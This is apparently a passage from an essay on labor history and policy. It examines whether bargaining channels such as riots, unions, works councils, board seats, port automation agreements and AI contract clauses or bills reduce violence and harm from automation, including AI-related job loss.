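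In Nottinghamshire, by contrast, bargaining and violence alternated. Two weeks after the first big attack, the hosiers, who employed the knitters, publicly recommended a return to the old prices, and the attacks eased for the summer. But some hosiers kept using wide frames, which women and apprentices could operate, to make cheap stockings, and the attacks resumed in November. The violence eased again when the hosiers agreed on new prices, but returned once the knitters saw that many hosiers were ignoring the agreement.

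This sequence is good evidence that a settlement can reduce violence, though the knitters may have stopped because they were earning more rather than because someone had listened to them. The settlements failed because the hosiers who signed could not bind the others, so employers who kept to the agreed pay lost business to competitors who cut it. A voluntary promise by a few companies to limit their use of AI would have the same weakness.

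Hobsbawm called this kind of machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". He distinguished it from hostility to machines themselves, which he thought was rarer and weaker than later writers claimed. Knitters worked in scattered cottages, mostly on frames rented from the hosiers, and had no strike fund. Their strikes were easy to break, but smashing the frames kept anyone else from working on them. He cited riots in the Northumberland coalfield in the 1740s that won miners a sizable raise, and weavers' riots of 1726–27 after which Parliament approved a collective agreement. His examples were not a random sample, and he admitted he couldn't tell how much employers' reluctance to buy machines contributed to the workers' victories.

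If riot was a way of bargaining, legal bargaining should be able to replace it. Early in 1812, just after Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, the Nottinghamshire knitters formed a committee to lobby for a bill regulating their trade. In April two men shot and wounded a hosier who had reportedly cut two women's wages and told them to "tell Ned Ludd". Randall thinks the continuing disorder helped the hosiers defeat the bill.

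The debate suggests that the bill would have failed even without the attacks. According to the parliamentary record reprinted in Luddite Bicentenary's *The Framework-knitters Bill is rejected by the House of Lords* (2012), all four lords who spoke on July 24 opposed it, and none mentioned the attacks. They argued that the state should not interfere in wages or forbid a product that people wanted to buy.

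### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The best statistical evidence that labor-saving machines cause violence comes from the Swing riots of 1830, a farm laborers' uprising that helped bring about the Reform Act of 1832. Threshing, or beating grain loose from the husk, provided up to half of a laborer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive.

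Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, counted threshing machines in 9,674 parishes of England and Wales using farm surveys and newspaper advertisements from 1800 to 1830. They matched the machines to more than 3,000 cases of arson, machine-breaking and other unrest. Riots broke out in 13.6 percent of parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1 percent of parishes with one.

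Machines may not explain that difference, since farmers might have avoided buying them where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so parishes with more clay had fewer machines. Before 1830, those parishes had been no more or less violent than others. From this comparison, they estimate that each extra machine led to about 6.4 more riots.

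The estimate of 6.4 riots per machine can't be right for every machine. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines, which would imply 0.40 riots, but it had only 0.31. The estimate is probably too high because the newspaper records missed most machines. Of the 320 parishes where rioters are known to have attacked threshing machines, only 36, or 11 percent, had advertised one. If the records caught about one machine in nine everywhere, the effect would be closer to 0.7 riots per machine. This is still large, and the finding that machines caused riots doesn't depend on the exact number.

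The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns as in the other half, probably because laborers near towns could leave for other work. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed much of the common land, which left laborers with nowhere to graze a cow. These comparisons don't use the soil method, and Caprettini and Voth call them suggestive.

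No parish gave laborers a say over threshing machines, so the study can't show whether a say would have prevented riots. It does show that nearby factory work can, since laborers who could walk to a factory job were less likely to riot even though nobody had consulted them. Although rioters quickly lost their wage gains and courts passed 252 death sentences, the riots did reduce the use of threshing machines, which Hobsbawm found did not return on anything like the old scale.

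### Unions, works councils and board seats

Parliament legalized unions in 1824. Over the rest of the century, Hobsbawm writes, unions in most industries stopped trying to keep machines out and tried to "capture" them, so that union members would operate them at union rates. They did this through *collective bargaining*, in which a union negotiates a contract covering all the workers it represents. The contract is binding, and the threat of a strike gives the union a near veto over the changes its members care most about.

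Employers' refusal to bargain was a leading cause of labor violence in the United States. Philip Taft and Philip Ross concluded in *American Labor Violence* (1969) that the worst of it came when employers tried to destroy a union or refused to recognize it. Violence declined after the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gave workers a legal way to win recognition. Taft and Ross worked from historical cases without a comparison group, and a recovering economy and a more restrained government may also have contributed to the decline. Still, their history is some of the most direct evidence that giving workers a binding say can reduce violence.

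Much of Europe adds two other channels. One is the *works council*, which employees of a workplace elect to deal with management. In Germany an employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that monitors workers' behavior or performance, and a conciliation board decides if the two sides can't agree. The council can only advise on whether to replace workers with machines, but it can force the employer to negotiate severance pay and has a binding say over it. The council may not call a strike.

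Workers in larger German companies also elect members of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. They fill a third of the seats in companies with more than 500 employees and half in those with more than 2,000. Where workers fill half the seats, the shareholders' side can still choose the chair, who breaks ties.

### The bargain in the West Coast ports

One of the most thorough bargains over automation began on the docks of the US West Coast. The ports had more than 20 major strikes and about 1,300 local stoppages between 1934 and 1948, according to *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (Keesling, 1979). In 1957, leaders of the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU) decided that mechanization was coming anyway and that they should bargain for something in return for accepting it.

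ILWU Local 19's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement (M&M)* (1960) gives the text of the deal, in which the union gave up rules that had protected jobs and set the pace of work. The 2,100-pound limit on crane loads now applied only where the operation had not changed. Longshoremen no longer had to unpack and repack cargo that arrived already stacked. The minimum crew in a ship's hold fell from eight to four. Employers could introduce new crew sizes before an arbitrator had ruled on them, and the men had to keep working during disputes.

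In return, the employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, making $29 million in all. Part of it paid for early retirement, and part guaranteed a minimum weekly wage if mechanization reduced the work. The guarantee did not cover work lost to a fall in trade. If the union broke the deal, the employers could withhold up to $13,650 for each day of a stoppage, roughly one day's share of their yearly payment.

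FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* estimates that the deal saved the industry about $200 million by 1966, so the men got roughly 15 cents of every dollar saved. Keesling cites another estimate that puts the employers' net gain at $120 million. More than a third of voting members opposed the agreement.

The wage guarantee never paid out, because trade grew and work stayed plentiful. In 1966 the union shared out the surplus, paying $1,223 to each of 8,726 men, and agreed to a new contract without a guarantee. Shipping containers then took over, and the hours longshoremen worked fell from 24 million in 1969 to 12 million in 1977, though they moved more cargo than ever.

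In July 1971 the union began its first coastwide strike in 23 years, mainly over who would pack and unpack containers. It lasted 134 days, not counting a court-ordered pause, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1974). The settlement restored a guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week for fully registered men and 18 for the junior group known as Class B. The 1960 bargain had postponed the conflict for a decade, and when it came, it was a long, lawful strike.

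### Who was left out in San Francisco

The 1960 guarantees covered only "present fully registered" men. Lim (2015) recounts in *Automation and San Francisco Class “B” Longshoremen* that San Francisco's ports had taken on 743 new longshoremen as Class B in 1959, about 60 percent of them young Black men. They got the jobs that registered men left unfilled, mostly heavy work in the hold. They had no part in the union's decisions and no vote on the 1960 agreement. The first productivity gains came from heavier loads and smaller crews rather than new machines, so these men bore much of the burden.

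In 1963 the union and the employers removed 82 of them from the register. About 85 percent of the 82 were Black. Most thought the decision unjust, and a group of them fought it for 18 years, as far as the Supreme Court, before losing. Lim draws on interviews that a friend of one of the men recorded, so the account is sympathetic to them, but nobody disputes that they had no vote.

The 82 men had been shut out, had lost their living and had a clear target for their anger, but Lim describes no campaign of violence. They quit, refused orders, formed a committee and went to court. Perhaps the courts gave them enough hope to persist. The group is too small to show much about how often exclusion leads to violence, since violence is rare even among people with good reason to be angry.

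### The East Coast dispute of 2024 and 2025

The East Coast dockworkers' union, the International Longshoremen's Association, took a harder line on automation. Its members struck for three days in October 2024. They returned to work after employers offered a 62 percent raise over six years, leaving automation to be negotiated by January 15, 2025. Talks broke down in November over semi-automated cranes, according to Transport Topics' *Port Strike Averted as Dockworkers Ratify New Contract*. In December, President-elect Donald Trump sided with the dockworkers, writing that automation saved too little money to justify the harm.

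The two sides reached a deal a week before the deadline. Fortune (2025), citing an anonymous source, reported that the deal let ports bring in more technology if they also hired new workers, and that it ruled out full automation. The Maritime Executive noted that the union's president, Harold Daggett, claimed "full protections against automation" without giving details. In February, the International Longshoremen's Association (2025) announced that nearly 99 percent of voting members had approved the contract, which runs until September 30, 2030.

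| | West Coast, 1960 | East Coast, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What employers gained | Freedom to change crews and use labor-saving machines | More room for new technology, short of full automation |
| What workers gained | A $29 million fund for retirement and a wage guarantee | A 62 percent raise and, reportedly, new hires when ports add technology |
| Strike before the deal | None | Three days |
| Members voting no | More than a third | About 1 percent |

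In the 1960 deal, the union gave up work rules for money, whereas the East Coast union kept a limit on the machines. The East Coast deal's promise of new jobs also helps future dockworkers, whom the 1960 deal ignored. But the East Coast deal worked partly because a short strike by tens of thousands of people can hold up a large share of the country's imports. Most workers, including copywriters and bookkeepers, don't have that much leverage.

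Daggett told his members that they "now have labor peace for the next six years", according to Fortune (2025). Even a channel that works well makes the people who run it visible. FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports* reported that, according to the union, Daggett had received death threats during the strike. Nobody has said publicly who sent them.

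### Whether works councils and board seats slow automation

Research finds little sign that worker representation stops workplaces from adopting machines. In *Robots, Digitalization, and Worker Voice*, Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini compared more than 20,000 European workplaces and found that those with employee representation were more likely to use robots. Large, profitable workplaces tend to have both, so the link may not be causal, even after adjusting for size and industry. Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes (2019) found that German workplaces with works councils generally had less digital equipment, but councils seemed to encourage it where many workers did physically demanding jobs, apparently because it reduced the strain.

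The strongest study of board seats uses a change in German law. Stock corporations founded before August 1994 had to give workers a third of the seats even if they were small, but small ones founded later did not. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared the two groups in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021). Board seats had no effect on wages or on labor's share of income, and companies with worker directors invested slightly more in equipment, if anything. A similar right that Finland gave workers in larger companies in 1991 had at most small benefits for job security and pay.

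Giving workers board seats also doesn't seem to reduce strikes much. In *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022), Jäger, Noy and Schoefer studied reforms across countries from the 1960s to the 2010s and found no effect on the quality of industrial relations. They suggest that the laws give workers little real authority and that countries which pass them already consult workers informally. If so, the same law might do more in the United States, where employers consult workers less, but nobody has tried it there.

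Bargaining institutions may do more to change who is harmed by automation. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen and colleagues found that German manufacturing workers exposed to robots mostly kept a job with the same employer, often in a different task. Young people lost out because factories created fewer jobs for new entrants. Germany's unions and works councils are a plausible reason, though the study could not isolate their effect. As in San Francisco in 1960, existing workers were protected at the expense of those who came next.

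None of these studies measured threats or violence. They support the narrower conclusion that employers who fear worker representation would block new technology have little evidence for that fear.

### Contract clauses and bills on AI

American unions have begun to write AI protections into their contracts. Video game performers approved such a contract in July 2025 after a strike of nearly a year. It requires companies to get a performer's consent before making a digital replica and to disclose how they will use it, and it lets performers suspend that consent during a strike. In 2023, Las Vegas hotel workers won severance pay of $2,000 for each year of service if technology eliminates their job, a provision similar in purpose to the 1960 fund.

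The news organization Politico's contract required it to give the journalists' union 60 days' notice of new technology that would significantly change their work. In late 2025 an arbitrator ruled that the company had broken the contract by launching AI tools without proper notice or adequate human oversight. The clause worked because somebody outside the company could enforce it, whereas the Nottingham knitters had agreements but no arbitrator to enforce them.

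Laws could extend such rights to people without a union, but most of the recent proposals are weaker.

| Proposal | What it would do or does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California's "No Robo Bosses" bill (SB 7) | Notice of automated systems in employment decisions, and human review of firings | Passed by the legislature, vetoed in October 2025 |
| Illinois's HB 3773 | Notice when employers use AI in hiring, firing and similar decisions, and a ban on discriminatory use | In force since January 2026 |
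| New York's layoff form | Asks whether automation caused a mass layoff | In use since March 2025 |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, by Senators Hawley and Warner | Quarterly reports to the government on layoffs due to AI | Introduced in November 2025, not passed that year |
| European Union directive on platform work | Human oversight of automated management, and consultation of workers' representatives | Adopted in 2024, with national laws due by December 2, 2026 |

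Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the California bill because he thought its notice rules were too broad and would cover harmless software. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked for a law extending protections against automated management to all workers, but the European Commission doesn't have to propose one.

Only the European directive comes close to giving workers a say before the decision. Under the Illinois law, people learn that AI is being used to evaluate them, and employers use the New York form to notify the state of layoffs they have already decided on. Information can help workers organize or sue, but it doesn't by itself count as participation. The information may also be poor; Bloomberg reported that in the New York form's first few months, no employer had ticked the box for automation.

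A right to notice and consultation would be more useful if it also required the employer to compensate workers, as German social plans do. The employer could still automate, but workers would get a share of the savings, and the two sides could negotiate over more than whether to automate. Consulting workers after the employer has signed a contract with the AI vendor risks the frustration effect that Folger found in his pay experiment.

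### Most exposed workers have no union

In 2024, 5.9 percent of private-sector workers in the United States belonged to a union, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In finance and in professional and technical services, where much of the work is writing, analysis and programming that AI can do, the rate was below 2 percent. At that rate, a bank with 1,000 employees would have fewer than 20 union members, probably too few to force it to negotiate. Even in Germany, fewer than half of private-sector employees have a works council.

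Collective bargaining therefore covers too few people to do much about anger over AI in the near future. Expanding it would help, but winning recognition and a first contract often takes more than a year, and software can change a job faster than that. Veilleux-Lepage's "tempo problem" is especially serious here.

People whom companies never hire are in an even weaker position, because every workplace channel is open only to people with jobs. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), by Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini, followed about 285,000 American companies and found that junior employment fell at those that adopted generative AI, mainly because they hired fewer juniors, not because they dismissed more. A company that shrinks this way lays no one off, so it owes no notice or severance, and a union may have nothing to object to.

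A 23-year-old who sends out 200 applications and gets no answer also can't tell whether AI, a weak economy or better candidates are the reason, so she can't be sure whom to blame. She can vote, and a legislature could tax automation or pay for training, but she has no hearing to attend. Unions could bargain for a minimum number of trainees, as some craft unions have long done, and the reported East Coast promise of new hires is a step toward that.

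### Job loss and unrest so far

The evidence on job loss through 2025 was mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied payroll records for *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same jobs saw no such decline. A study of Danish workers by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. The Budget Lab at Yale found no clear disruption in the American labor market as a whole.

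These findings can all be true, since a loss concentrated among the youngest workers barely changes a national average. Interest rates and earlier over-hiring in technology may also explain part of the decline among the young. American employers blamed AI for about 55,000, or less than 5 percent, of the 1.2 million job cuts they announced in 2025, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Companies may cite AI to impress investors and leave it off a state form to avoid trouble, so neither count is very reliable. All of these data predate the more capable models of 2026.

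No known attack or credible threat over AI in 2026 was clearly motivated by a lost job. But earlier waves of automation changed how people voted. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) found that Western Europeans more exposed to industrial robots gave more support to the radical right. This backlash was lawful, and it came from people who had other parties to choose from and, in most cases, other jobs.

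In the Swing study, threshing machines caused the most unrest where they took a whole village's winter income at once and the nearest factory was far away. Caprettini and Voth point out that later technologies mostly spread gradually and affected small parts of the workforce. So far AI has mainly hurt young people in large cities, who may find other work and don't share an employer or a neighborhood. The Swing findings suggest the danger would be greater in a town that depends on one call center or back office if the owner replaced most of the staff within a few months. Workers there are also unlikely to have a union.
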